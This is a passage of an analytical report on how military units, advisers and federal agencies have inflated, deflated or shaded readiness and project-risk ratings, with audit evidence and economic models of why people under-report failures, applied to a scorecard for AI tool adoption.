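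| Aircraft | Rate before the order | Officials in September 2019 | Averaged 80% over fiscal 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16C | 70% | It "should" reach 80% | No |
| F-22 | 49% | It would miss | No |
| F-35A | 55% | It would miss | No |
| F/A-18E/F Super Hornet | About 50% | It had passed 80% | No |

Weeks before the deadline, Lieutenant General Mark Kelly said at a public conference that the Air Force's two newest fighters would both fall short. An order from the top of the Pentagon evidently does not always produce a favourable report. By then, however, candour carried fairly little risk, because Mattis had left office and his successor, Mark Esper, had already told the Senate the same thing in July.

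The Pentagon had also narrowed the target for the F-35. According to GAO, guidance from November 2018 applied the target only to aircraft from the sixth production lot onwards, which had a slightly higher rate than the whole fleet. The F-35 still missed the target. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that individual units had reached 80% for short periods on deployment, but that no significant part of the fleet had sustained that rate.

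The Navy announced on 24 September 2019 that the Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version, the Growler, had passed 80%. It credited maintenance methods borrowed from commercial industry. Esper had also mentioned periodic inspections, extra maintenance staff and better data on spare parts. A rise from about 50% to 80% in a year would be remarkable, which raises the question of how much of it came from repairs and how much from how aircraft were counted.

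The percentage depends heavily on which aircraft are counted. By the Navy's figures, 80% meant 343 Super Hornets, which implies a total of about 429, but the Navy had 546 in 2018, according to Air Force Times. *Availability and Use of the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet Fighter Aircraft* (2023), a Congressional Budget Office study, explains that such differences usually arise because the Pentagon counts only aircraft held by operational squadrons, leaving out those in depots or storage. As a share of all 546 aircraft, 343 is 62.8%.

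Navy secretary Richard Spencer said in August 2018 that 270 aircraft, apparently Super Hornets, were working, which would be 49.5% of the fleet. If both counts used the same standard, the Navy gained 73 working jets, and the share of the whole fleet rose by about 13 points instead of 30. But Air Force Times describes Spencer's 270 as "fully" mission capable, which normally means able to perform every mission, while Mattis asked only that jets be able to perform at least one. Some of the 73 may have come from the easier standard. This calculation is rough, because the size of the fleet may have changed over the year, but it suggests that the Navy made real repairs and that the headline percentages exaggerated them.

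Timing also helped the Navy. GAO found that its rates generally improved over fiscal 2019 and reached 80% at times, but averaged less for the year. Mattis, however, had asked for 80% by the end of the year, not throughout it. The Pentagon then dropped the target for 2020, and an official said it wanted a more "holistic" view of readiness.

The Navy also had two systems for measuring the availability of the same aircraft. DECKPLATE records how many hours each aircraft was available. AMSRR takes a daily snapshot in which a commander says whether the aircraft will be ready to fly that day. If mechanics work on a jet from ten at night until six in the morning, it is available for 16 hours out of 24. The hours-based system gives it 67% for the day, and the snapshot gives it 100%.

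The Navy used the snapshot to judge its progress towards 80%. Its officials told GAO that the snapshot better reflects whether the fleet could "fight tonight". This is partly fair, because night-time repairs do no harm if nobody needs the jet at night. But the snapshot is a commander's forecast, so optimism can inflate it more easily. In fiscal 2019 it gave higher rates than the hours-based system for all 19 types of Navy and Marine aircraft that GAO reviewed.

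The Navy ran both systems at once, which lets outsiders compare them over time. CBO's *DECKPLATE and AMSRR* (2023) did so for 585 Super Hornets from March 2017 to September 2021. The snapshot rate exceeded the hours-based rate by nine percentage points in 2017 and 22 in 2021. From 2018 to 2021 the snapshot rate rose, while the hours-based rate had no clear trend. By 2021 the snapshot system showed aircraft as available for the entire month in 28% of cases, compared with 2% in the hours-based system.

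A difference in method explains why one rate is higher than the other, but not why the gap between them more than doubled. CBO found no clear reason for the wider gap and suggested that commanders might have become more optimistic. The widening is some of the best evidence that ratings rose without an equal improvement in readiness. It is much weaker evidence of pressure from above, because CBO did not investigate why commanders answered as they did.

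CBO also tested for inflated ratings and found evidence against them. If commanders had been marking broken jets as ready, the correlation between the snapshot rate and flying hours should have fallen markedly, but it did not. It was 0.68 over the whole period, higher than the 0.60 for the hours-based rate.

The test can't detect every kind of inflation, however. If *x* is an aircraft's honest rate, *y* is its flying hours, and every commander reports *a* + *bx* instead of *x*, with *b* above zero, then:

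corr(*a* + *bx*, *y*) = corr(*x*, *y*)

If all commanders added ten points to their readiness ratings, the correlation would not change. Nobody can report more than 100%, so the inflation could not be perfectly even. The test would catch commanders who made up ratings haphazardly, but it could easily miss a general drift towards optimism.

The hours-based system had serious errors of its own. In 59% of the months in which it showed a Super Hornet as fully available, the aircraft did not fly at all, compared with 2% for the snapshot. Navy experts told CBO that most of these hours-based entries were mistakes. These errors can't explain the gap, because when CBO removed them, the average hours-based rate fell from 40% to 39%, which makes the gap slightly wider.

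The average Super Hornet flew fewer hours in 2021 than in 2017, which doesn't suggest a healthier fleet. But fewer jets sat idle for a whole month and fewer flew very long hours, so the flying was more evenly spread, as one would expect if mechanics had brought some long-grounded jets back into use. Squadrons may also have moved more repairs to the night. This would raise the snapshot rate without adding any available hours, and it would be a real benefit to a commander who flies by day.

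The repairs were at least partly real, but most of the rise in the snapshot rate after 2018 does not appear in the hours. Nobody has established how much of that unmatched rise came from better scheduling and how much came from overoptimistic forecasting.

The Air Force's later record also suggests that pressure from the defence secretary wasn't enough to push the rates up. The Air Force and the Navy had received the same order, but GAO found that from fiscal 2018 to 2023 the rates rose for every Navy tactical aircraft it reviewed and fell for every Air Force one. That finding covers the whole period, so it can't exclude a brief rise in the Air Force's rates in 2019, while the order was in force.

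### Ratings that were too low, and reporting that improved

Since a poor report can bring help, some units have exaggerated their shortages. One officer told Wong and Gerras that units arriving in a war zone recorded "a shortage annex for everything", and the Army replaced equipment they had never lost. This is a single account, and it concerns supply records rather than readiness ratings, but it suggests that the direction of a false report depends on what the unit can gain from it. One of the ten Marine squadrons in the 2018 audit reported that it lacked the resources for all eight of its essential tasks, although it had enough aircraft for them. Its commander expected a shortage of aircraft later, and the auditors did not suggest that he was trying to get more.

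Army regulations have also required inaccurate reports. GAO found in 2011 that new rules made every unit just back from deployment report C-5, whatever its real condition. Active units spent about six months of a three-year cycle in this phase. The rules gave the Army the easy way it wanted to identify recently returned units, but the Pentagon and Congress could no longer see which of those units were still fit to respond to an emergency. GAO recommended a separate label for returning units, but the Pentagon disagreed, saying other data were available.

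If anything, these ratings were mostly too low, and they did not depend on commanders fearing for their careers. They also complicate the study of trends, because returning units reported their actual state before the 2010 rules. A researcher who compared C-levels from 2009 and 2011 would find a drop caused partly by the regulation.

In the same review, GAO found that reporting had improved in other ways. The Army and the Marines had previously relied on the commander's judgement alone to assess a unit's ability to carry out an assigned mission. The new rules required figures on personnel and equipment to support the assessment. That makes an inflated assessment harder to defend, although Marine officials told GAO that some units had improperly altered equipment figures that the system had filled in for them.

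Tillson, Atwell and colleagues (2000), in *Independent Review of DoD's Readiness Reporting System*, were more positive still. Congress had ordered the review, and the team interviewed over 400 people. They concluded that reporting had improved significantly in recent years and that unit reports helped commanders raise problems with their superiors, which is the opposite of what the critics describe. However, the Pentagon office responsible for readiness sponsored the work. The improvements the team praised were also mainly in what the system covered and who could see the results, and wider coverage doesn't make each rating more truthful. The review was published in November 2000, a month before the Osprey squadron began to falsify its records.

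## What happens when people rate the progress of something they must deliver?

A battalion commander's readiness report describes the state of a unit, and shortages of soldiers or spare parts are often someone else's fault. The leader of a Pace-Setting Project has to make an AI tool succeed and also report on its progress, so bad news about the tool reflects badly on the leader. Auditors have examined ratings by two other groups in a similar position: American military teams that trained foreign forces and graded their improvement, and federal officials who publicly rated the risk of technology projects they were supposed to deliver.

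A project's score can rise while the project stays the same if someone reports a false rating, loosens the definition of a good one, or skips the measurement. Suppose an AI tool gives wrong answers 12% of the time, and a "green" rating requires an error rate below 10%. The project leader could report 9%, persuade the office to raise the limit to 15%, or skip this quarter's test and reuse last quarter's 8%. An auditor with recent test results would catch the false 9%. But if the office had raised the limit, the reported 12% would be accurate, and if the leader had skipped the test, there would be no recent results to check.

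### Ratings that rose before departure

When Wong and Gerras asked officers about dishonesty at senior levels, the officers often cited readiness ratings for partner forces, the local units that Americans trained and advised. The ratings changed with the American unit's arrival and departure. A colonel recalled that they dropped to red when the colonel's unit arrived, and added, "I'm ready to leave – they go from yellow to green." The unit reviewed the reports with the commanding general every 90 days, and the colonel said that "Everyone wanted to believe what they wanted to believe."

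This pattern helps the American unit, because a low first rating leaves room for improvement and a high last one suggests that the tour achieved something. Three American units in a row could each report taking the same battalion from red to green. Real progress could explain the rise during each tour but not the drop at the next handover, because a force that was green in June should still be close to green when new advisers arrive in July.

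Some of this pattern might come from honest judgement. Newcomers may compare the partner force with American soldiers, while officers about to leave compare it with the force they met a year earlier. The partner force may also get worse for a while if it loses the advisers who arranged its fuel and air support. Wong and Gerras did not match ratings to deployment dates, so we know officers recognised the pattern but not how common or large it was.

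### How mentors graded Afghan units

*Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending there, examined the system that the coalition had used since 2005 to rate Afghan forces. The coalition graded army battalions and police districts from level 1, the best, to level 4. Officials described a level 1 unit as capable of "independent operations", although the formal definitions generally allowed it some coalition support. In March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units were at level 1.

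Foreign military teams assigned the grades, usually every month. Mentor teams advised an Afghan unit, while partner teams also planned and carried out operations with it. American advisers had been in a similar position in Vietnam, where they graded the security of hamlets under the Hamlet Evaluation System. In Afghanistan, regional commands collected the grades, a headquarters in Kabul combined them, and the Pentagon reported summaries to the president and Congress. The results mattered because the United States planned to start withdrawing troops in July 2011 if security allowed, as PBS's *Rating System of Afghan Forces 'Not Reliable'* (2010) noted when the audit came out.

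For the police, mentors filled in a checklist that turned their answers into a grade. Counts of personnel, training and equipment made up 70% of the measures. The rest came from 156 questions that mentors answered with "yes", "no" or "not observed", and the form produced a grade even if they left many unanswered. Army mentors used looser methods, with these counts making up about half of the factors.

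SIGAR's auditors visited 18 army and police units and found supply problems interfering with operations at every one, including those at level 1, the highest rating. The top-rated police district of Bati Kot had ten vehicles but only three capable drivers, and its rating counted only the vehicles. One army battalion earned the top grade for personnel because it had 795 soldiers on its books for 796 posts. Only 469 of them, or 59%, were present for duty, which would have put the battalion at level 3 for personnel.

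These ratings were too high, but the mentors had not necessarily lied. A police mentor in Kunduz complained that the form's result "indicates a much higher level of competence than I am trying to report". Commanders could change a grade after the form produced it, but that evidently did not satisfy this mentor. SIGAR blamed weak measures, poor training and a shortage of mentors. It did not report that superiors had pressed mentors for better grades.

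The Afghan units had a reason to want lower grades. An army unit at level 1, the top grade, could expect fewer mentors, and a police unit that stayed at level 1 would eventually lose all its mentors, along with the protection, supplies and money that came with them. Army units feared that reaching the top meant "you're on your own". The mentors, who wrote the assessments, had an interest in higher grades because a better grade suggested that their work was succeeding.

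Yet mentors often reported bad news. Of the 51 army units that held the top grade at some point between February 2009 and January 2010, 20 dropped at least one level during that period. So did 22 of the 31 top-rated police districts. Mentors who always protected their own record would not have reported so many declines. Separate coalition teams checked army units before they received the top grade, but nobody checked police districts this way. The checks may help explain why a smaller share of army units dropped, but the police also suffered badly from desertions, reassignments and a lack of sustained mentoring.

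### Grades without a visit

Between September 2009 and February 2010, mentors failed to submit 8% to 44% of the police assessments due each month. Headquarters staff filled the gaps with earlier ratings, some four months old, and did not mark them as old. Staff had noticed that the figures changed suspiciously little from month to month, but did not have enough people to investigate.

Some reports were missing because mentor teams were changing over or because of technical faults, and others because the district had no mentor or was too dangerous to visit. The districts without fresh reports were therefore probably worse than average. One overstretched team in Kabul continued to submit assessments while sometimes telephoning its police districts instead of visiting them.

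In the northern district of Baghlan-e Jadid, the police reached level 1 in August 2008, held it for nine months and "graduated" in June 2009, the only police in the country to get that far. The coalition withdrew its mentors and stopped assessing the district, but the March 2010 summary still listed the district at level 1. SIGAR's auditors had asked to visit in February, and American police mentors told them the area was not secure. A headquarters official said the force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions".

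The police in Waza Zadran, in the east of the country, had also reached the top grade, and in April 2009 they were still due to graduate. But mentors were still responsible for the district, and in July they reported that only six of the 53 authorised police officers were in place. By February 2010 the district had dropped to level 4. If Waza Zadran had graduated in the spring, it might well have kept its top grade too.

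A lack of assessments could also make the police look worse. In some reports to Congress, the Pentagon gave the lowest grade to police units that mentors had never assessed. This was cautious, but it distorts any trend. Once a mentor visits such a unit and honestly rates it at level 3, the next report shows an improvement, even if the police have learned nothing.

### A new top rating

The coalition replaced the system in April 2010 and kept adjusting the new one. Two GAO directors described the effect to Congress in July 2012 (Johnson and Pickup, 2012, *Afghanistan Security*). In January 2011, the top rating was "independent", for units that could carry out all their missions without coalition help. By August, it was "independent with advisors", for units that could call on coalition forces when necessary. The minimum for personnel and equipment fell from 85% of the authorised level to 75%.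 A battalion with 80% of its authorised soldiers and equipment, too few for the top rating before the change, now met that requirement without adding any.

The coalition also dropped some of the requirements for validating units. In April 2012 the Pentagon reported that 15 of 219 army units and 39 of 435 police units held the top rating, and acknowledged that the changes were partly responsible for the increase. That admission is good evidence that a new definition raised the count, because the Pentagon had an incentive to credit the whole increase to better Afghan forces. But Johnson and Pickup do not say how much of the increase came from real improvement, and they note that GAO had found the assessments reliable enough to support broad statements about capability.

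SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) puts less weight on the new definitions. The coalition renamed the ratings four times between April 2010 and August 2011, but SIGAR found that the standards for the overall rating stayed generally consistent. Some thresholds for particular areas did change. For instance, the share of critical items an army unit needed for the second-highest equipment rating fell from more than 85% to 75%.

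Changing the definition can also make the people being rated look worse. The share of Afghan army units with the top grade was 23% under the old system in March 2010 and only 7% under the new one two years later, even after the standard had become easier. The army may have got worse, but it seems more likely that the new top rating was harder to earn than the old one.

By SIGAR's count, the number of top-rated army units then rose from 20 in January 2012 to 93 in July 2013. The definition did not change in that period, so it does not explain this increase. The army may have improved, but the coalition was also preparing to leave, which is when the colonel's ratings had turned green. SIGAR did not test the Afghan units itself, and the number of unassessed units also grew as advisers went home. The rules did not specify how much evidence an adviser had to give for a rating, so the written assessments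 may not show whether the army improved.

In July 2013 the coalition replaced this system as well, because senior leaders found it hard to read, inconsistently applied and not useful. The new reports graded whole brigades, and their top rating was "fully capable". The changes may have been sensible, but they ended the only series of ratings in which anyone could have checked whether the 93 units kept theirs.

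### The Pentagon's missing red projects

Federal technology projects are a civilian example. In June 2009 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, launched the IT Dashboard, a public website covering more than 700 major technology investments. Each agency's chief information officer rates the risk that an investment will miss its goals, and the site displays the rating as green, yellow or red. OMB holds these officers accountable for the results, though they don't build the systems themselves. It also put their names and photographs beside the investments.

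OMB used the ratings to choose projects for review sessions, which could lead to a project being restructured or ended. It credited the early sessions with cutting lifetime costs by $3 billion. The reviews made the ratings useful to taxpayers, but they also gave officials a reason to avoid red ratings.

GAO's *Information Technology Dashboard* (2012) covers almost three years of risk ratings from six agencies. The Pentagon had 87 active investments in March 2012 and had never rated any of them red, meaning high or moderately high risk. About 85% of its ratings were green. At four of the other agencies, between 4% and 12% of ratings were red. The National Science Foundation had no red ratings either, but it never had more than five investments on the dashboard, and most of them were already in operation.

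Some Pentagon projects rated green were in obvious trouble. The Air Force's new accounting system, DEAMS, was two years late, and its estimated lifetime cost had risen by about $500 million from an original $1.1 billion. Users found that it could not produce financial reports fit for an audit. An Army supply system was rated green with the comment "no outstanding issues or concerns", although it was about two years late and $300 million over its original estimate.

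Pentagon officials told GAO that these overruns were small compared with the department's total technology spending, that large projects took seven years on average, and that each project had a plan to reduce its risks. But under the department's own guidance, managers were supposed to judge a project against its own budget and schedule. Hardly any single overrun would count as serious compared with the department's total spending. Managers were also supposed to carry out a risk plan and then reassess the risk, so having a plan did not by itself justify a green rating.

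The Pentagon also had an unusual definition of red, which it used only for projects that it had restructured or cancelled, or planned to. A red rating came too late to warn anyone, because the department had already decided to act. This may be why a project with a two-year delay could stay green without anyone knowingly entering a false figure.

GAO also found a possible motive. Slides for the Pentagon's 2011 ratings exercise mentioned a need to "balance" the ratings and advised that yellow or red ones could lead to an OMB review. The likelihood of a review has no bearing on whether a project is at risk, even if the slides were only meant to describe the consequences of each colour. GAO concluded that the Pentagon was masking significant risks. It did not show that anyone had changed a project's colour because of the slides, but they are better evidence than most audits produce because they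 show what officials were considering when they chose the ratings.

"DOD has high-risk projects, it's pretty well-known and clear," GAO's David Powner said in Nextgov's *GAO raps Defense for transparency* (2012). The Pentagon agreed to reconsider its rating method, but in InformationWeek's *GAO Spotlights 190 Troubled IT Projects*, published after December 2013, Powner still reported that it had rated no investments red. By April 2015 the Pentagon had given some red ratings, including five among the 25 of its projects that GAO examined next.

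### What GAO found when it made its own ratings

For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), auditors rated 95 projects at 15 agencies and compared the results with the public ratings for April 2015. They started from each project's risk register, the list of possible problems that its own team keeps. They combined the probability and impact of each risk into a weight of up to 27, and averaged the weights. An average below 3 was green, from 3 to just under 9 was yellow, and 9 or more was red. In GAO's own example, ten risks have these weights:

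(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 9 + 27) / 10 = 4.3, or yellow

The auditors then lowered ratings based on cost and schedule data, review-board briefings and outside reports. They saw more risk than the chief information officer in 60 projects, the same risk in 22 and less in 13.

| Public rating | GAO green | GAO yellow | GAO red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
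| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

GAO rated three times as many projects red as the agencies did. Random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided result. Much of GAO's information came from the project teams, so in many cases somebody inside the agency had recorded serious risks that the agency's public rating did not reflect.

But the table also shows that GAO gave red ratings to 38% of the projects that agencies had rated green (23 of 61) and to only 33% of those that agencies had rated red (4 of 12). If officials had simply made every project look somewhat better than it was, GAO should also have found the projects they still rated red to be the worst. The two methods apparently measured rather different things. The audit is therefore good evidence that the agencies were more lenient than GAO, but weaker evidence that their ratings were dishonest.

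GAO's method also had flaws. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said that project teams sometimes exaggerate a risk to get management's attention, which would make GAO's rating too harsh. The rating could also be too lenient if a team's risk register left out important details. The Commerce Department's chief information officer rated one project yellow, and even considered red, partly because the team had listed only generic risks and was not open about its work. GAO rated the same project green because its listed risks were low and its cost and schedule were close to plan.

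GAO judged 19 of the Pentagon's 25 projects to be riskier than their public ratings indicated, four to be equally risky and two to be less risky. It also saw more risk in 41 of the 70 projects (59%) at other agencies. But the Pentagon had 14 of the 23 projects that were rated green publicly but red by GAO, including the first stage of DEAMS. The department explained in its documents that its major projects were all "inherently high risk" and that it rated them relative to that baseline. Such a scale may help a manager compare projects within the Pentagon, but it misleads members of the public who take green to mean low risk.

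Out-of-date ratings explain part of the gap. The agencies had updated 55 of the 95 ratings that April, and GAO agreed with 17 of those, or 31%. It agreed with five of the other 40, or 13%. The Pentagon updated its ratings twice a year, so all 25 of its ratings were old. Using its June ratings would have raised the number of matches from four to ten, leaving 15 disagreements. GAO had chosen April because its audit began that month and might influence later ratings, so the Pentagon may have been a little more candid than usual in June.

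Six agencies checked whether a project had a process for managing risks, such as an up-to-date register, but ignored the risks themselves. A project could therefore rate well even if its register listed serious problems. GAO agreed with only two of these agencies' 14 ratings. Homeland Security reviewed red projects every month, yellow ones every quarter and green ones twice a year. This is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but a project wrongly rated green gets the least attention.

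Agencies could also remove a poor rating by reclassifying a project or resetting its targets. In 2013, GAO found that the Energy Department had reclassified several supercomputers as facilities and that the Commerce Department had decided to reclassify its satellite ground systems. Both decisions removed the projects from the Dashboard. GAO considered the projects clearly to be information technology, but the two departments disagreed. The Social Security Administration reset the planned cost and schedule of its projects every year. With yearly resets, a project that slips by four months a year for three years ends up a year late but never appears more than four months behind.

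The 2013 audit found 53 of 80 ratings consistent with the risks, 20 partly consistent and seven inconsistent. This was much better than the later result, but the difference may be due more to how GAO chose and assessed the projects than to any change in the agencies' candour. Five of the six agencies in the 2012 audit said that public rating had improved their data and made managers pay more attention to their projects, although one agency worried that managers would "perform to the test". GAO made 25 recommendations in 2016, and the agencies had fully carried out only 14 of them by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

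### Optimism, bad data and shaded reports

An audit usually reveals that a rating was wrong without revealing what the rater believed. Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, separated the two problems by modelling status errors and reporting bias as different stages. A manager may first misjudge the project and then shade the report. If *s* is the project's true state, *e* the manager's honest error and *b* the deliberate adjustment, the reported state *r* is:

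*r* = *s* + *e* + *b*

Suppose a project is 60% complete, but its manager believes it is 70% complete and reports 80%. An auditor would find an overstatement of 20 points, only half of it deliberate. If another manager reported 80% and believed it, the auditor would find the same gap.

Honest optimism is common enough to take seriously. Software projects take about 30% more effort than planned on average, although some of those plans may be deliberately low to win approval. Someone who has spent a year on a project may also find it hard to imagine it failing. Better data would reduce honest errors like these, but might do little about deliberately inflated ratings.

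Bad data can err more in one direction than the other. The Afghan army's ratings counted soldiers on the rolls instead of soldiers present, and desertion and leave could only make the count too high. A headquarters could therefore overstate its forces even if everyone reported honestly.

An investigator needs some record of what the rater thought at the time to tell optimism from deliberate shading. The Kunduz mentor believed that the unit was worse than its grade, so optimism cannot explain that case, and the form was apparently at fault. The Pentagon's slides show officials weighing something other than risk. The colonel's account suggests both shading and optimism, with officers adjusting the ratings and their superiors happy to believe them.

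Managers can also report a project's status as worse than it is. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) studied both optimistic and pessimistic bias in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. A pessimistic report may make a later success look more impressive, or bring extra money or attention, as Homeland Security's exaggerated risks were meant to do. An auditor who assumes that all bias is optimistic would miss the artificially low rating at the start of an adviser's tour.

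Survey research also suggests that what managers report depends partly on who receives it. Among 561 managers of information-system projects, selective reporting depended directly on the power of the executive receiving the report, how much the manager trusted that executive and how well the executive communicated. Optimistic shading reduced the quality of reports, and projects with better reporting tended to perform better. The survey relies on managers' own accounts and cannot firmly establish cause and effect, since a manager whose project is going well has less to hide. But it suggests that two equally honest managers with the same failing project might send different reports if only one of them trusts the boss.

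## Why would a reward for speed change what is reported about failures?

A manager may expect a failure report to bring help or blame, depending on whether they trust their boss. They may also wonder whether the failure would come out anyway. Economists have a simple way to combine these expectations, which shows how a reward for speed could tip the decision.

### The choice to report

Let *d* be the chance that a failure comes to light even if the person who noticed it says nothing. *L* is the penalty for having hidden it, and *c* is the cost of reporting it. The person reports the failure when:

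*d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the average penalty a person should expect for staying silent. The burden on the right may include an afternoon of paperwork, an angry superior or a delay to the next release. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | *d* | *L* | *c* | *d* × *L* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Silence |
| Discovery is more likely | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 15 | Report |
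| Reporting is cheaper | 0.1 | 50 | 4 | 5 | Report |

In the starting case, a person loses 5 on average by staying silent and 10 by reporting, so they say nothing. Tripling the chance of discovery raises the average loss from silence to 15, which makes reporting the better choice. Cutting the loss from reporting to 4 has the same effect, even though the chance of discovery hasn't changed.

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, use much the same condition for people deciding whether to confess a harmful act. In their model, anyone who stays silent has a probability *p* of being examined and pays a sanction *s* if caught. Anyone who confesses pays *r* instead. People who have done harm therefore confess if and only if *r* ≤ *ps*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*, all of them confess, and no one becomes more willing to do harm because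 the average penalty stays the same.

Harsher punishment for failures can therefore discourage people from reporting them. In the second case above, suppose that a superior adds a penalty of 10 for the failure itself, however it comes to light. Someone who reports the failure now faces a certain penalty of 20. Staying silent risks a penalty of 60, but the expected penalty is only 0.3 × 60 = 18, so silence is again the better choice for that person.

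A reward for apparent success has the same effect. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents whose proposed actions face audits, includes such a reward in its model. If *V* is the reward, a person who reports a failure gives it up, while a silent person loses it only if the failure comes out. Adapted to failure reports, the condition becomes:

*d* × (*L* + *V*) > *c* + *V*

In the second case, the team stops reporting failures again if the reward is above about 7. In the third, where reporting takes little effort but an unreported failure is unlikely to be discovered, a reward of just over 1 is enough to stop it. An easy reporting form therefore offers little protection if a team has a lot to lose by using it.

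An adoption-speed scorecard creates this kind of reward whenever a failure report would delay a release or drive users away. It may also lower *d*, since a team that replaces its model every month could retire a faulty version before anyone traces the fault to it. Because the Pentagon's scorecard does not count failures, any penalty for hiding one has to come from elsewhere, such as the law or ordinary discipline.

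The law can also discourage reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that organisations bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence from cyber insurance, where firms that want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Even an engineer with a sympathetic boss may hesitate to write a frank report if it could end up in court.

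The inequality leaves out duty, loyalty and self-deception. The officers who told Wong and Gerras that they sent accurate requests for casualty evacuation were probably acting from duty, not from fear of being caught. Loyalty can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whether someone feels it towards the people who rely on a tool or the colleagues who built it. Self-deception happens before anyone chooses whether to report. An engineer who has decided that a wrong answer was the user's fault sees no failure to report, and a higher penalty won't change that.

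People also have to guess *d*, and may guess badly. So the inequality is more useful for predicting which way reporting will move across a large organisation than for predicting what one person will do.

### Work that nobody measures

A reward for speed could reduce reporting even if nobody feared punishment, because finding and documenting failures takes time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) finds that when an employer can measure some tasks but not others, a strong reward for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one.

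In their model, an employee chooses how much effort *t*ᵢ to give each task *i*. The reward for one more unit of effort on that task is αᵢ, and *C* is the total burden of all the work. For every task that receives some effort, the employee's choice satisfies:

αᵢ = ∂*C*/∂*t*ᵢ

The employee keeps working on a task until the reward for a little more effort equals the extra burden. Suppose an hour spent on speed is as tiring as an hour spent investigating failures. The employee will then do both only if both earn the same reward for extra effort. If nobody can measure the investigations, they earn no reward, so with any reward for speed, the employee will put all their effort into speed.

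Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor is content to work, say, 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and will divide them as the owner asks. Even a small bonus for finishing early would move all 40 hours to speed, so the best contract has no bonus. Such bonuses are unusual in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and monitor quality. Rewarding speed may do little harm where somebody also checks the quality of the work.

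The result is less extreme when the two tasks compete only partly. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is:

α₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much more burdensome one task becomes when the employee does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the burden of the unmeasured task grows. Suppose *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 12, *C*₁₂ is 1 and *C*₂₂ is 2. The best reward for speed is then 10 − 6 = 4, much less than speed is worth by itself.

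But *C*₁₂ can also be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. For instance, software that records every answer may help a team both release new versions quickly and find errors. If *C*₁₂ is −1 in the same example, the best reward rises to 16. The theory therefore isn't an argument against all rewards for speed, and managers could investigate the sign of *C*₁₂.

Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about effort, not honesty. Writing down a known failure may take ten minutes, while finding its cause may take a week, so their result is better at predicting that engineers will neglect investigations than that they will conceal failures. They also assume that people will do some unmeasured work without extra pay, as many engineers surely do. In their model, when tasks can be separated, it is better to give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another.

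### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Rewards can also make the measure itself less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to "Goodhart's law". Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, each choosing the measure that had tracked national income most reliably. Many of these relationships then broke down, often most severely for the measure a country had chosen. Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once officials put pressure on it for control purposes.

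In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls his remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern in 1997. The number of people using an AI tool may be a fair sign of its usefulness as long as nothing depends on that number. Once funding depends on it, a commander can order everyone to log in on Monday morning, which raises the count without making the tool more useful.

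Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, and may therefore overlook manipulation. If so, officials who have publicly promised faster adoption may not scrutinise a favourable score very closely.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell concluded more broadly in the mid-1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor.

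One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints they were unlikely to resolve. If a department solves 30 of 100 crimes, its rate is 30%, but if it never records 40 of the unsolved ones, the rate becomes 30 out of 60, or 50%. The higher figure is misleading, and 40 victims get no investigation. Somebody can likewise leave out a failure report to protect a score.

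Campbell also noted that people trusted Chicago's census figures more than its vote counts, even though officials guarded the vote counts with elaborate precautions and the census with few. He thought people were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes and had only recently begun to depend on the census.

Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", and neither law predicts how large the distortion will be or how soon it will appear. He also thought some indicators in regular use, including the American cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively uncorrupted. The laws are a reason to check a scorecard's figures, but not proof that any particular figure is false.

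### When fewer reports mean more failures

A manager might try to protect against all this by adding the number of failure reports to the scorecard. But the number can fall while failures rise, as in this illustrative example:

| Quarter | Failures | Share reported | Reports | Under-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 80% | 32 | 20% |
| Second | 60 | 40% | 24 | 60% |

The manager sees reports fall from 32 to 24 and may congratulate the team on a 25% drop, even though failures have risen by 50%. If people reported 80% of failures in the first quarter, 24 reports in the second quarter would mean fewer failures only if people were still reporting more than 60% of them.

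Something similar seems to happen in mines. Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. On average, the miners had experienced 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49, so about 83% went unreported. Those who felt strong pressure to produce had more accidents than the others and reported fewer of them, so the mine's records could have made the most pressured crews look the safest. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the under-reporting, because the figures rely on the miners' memories and being hurt may itself make someone feel more pressure.

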